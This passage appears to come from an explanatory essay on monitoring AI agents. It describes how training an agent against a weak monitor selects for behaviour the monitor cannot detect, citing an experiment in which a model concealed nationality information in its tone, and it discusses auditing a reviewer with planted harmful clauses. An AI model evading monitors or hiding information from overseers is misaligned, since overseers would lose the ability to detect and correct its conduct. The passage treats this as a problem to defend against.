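Training an agent against a monitor can also make the monitor less trustworthy. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. Their loan experiment shows that an agent can evade a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the evasion, because in one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still hid the information in its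 tone. A firm would still be wise to keep some monitors out of the agent's training.

The manager doesn't have to trust each explanation separately if she knows how often the reviewer is wrong. The firm could plant harmful clauses among the drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Even if the reviewer caught all 50 of 50 planted clauses, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, and the planted clauses would cover only harms somebody had thought of. A broker could also check a random sample of real drafts and might find problems nobody had planted, but only those a broker would recognise.
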